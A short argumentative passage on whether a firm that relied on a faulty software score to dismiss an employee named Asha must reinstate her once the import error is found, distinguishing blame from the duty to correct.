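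A firm's reliance on software is a better reason not to punish the firm than to excuse it from fixing its mistake. Suppose the firm discovers the import error that cost Asha her job. The directors trusted the score they acted on, and that should count in their favor. But once they know her true score, they can offer her the job back, and if they refuse, the software is no longer the reason she is out of work.
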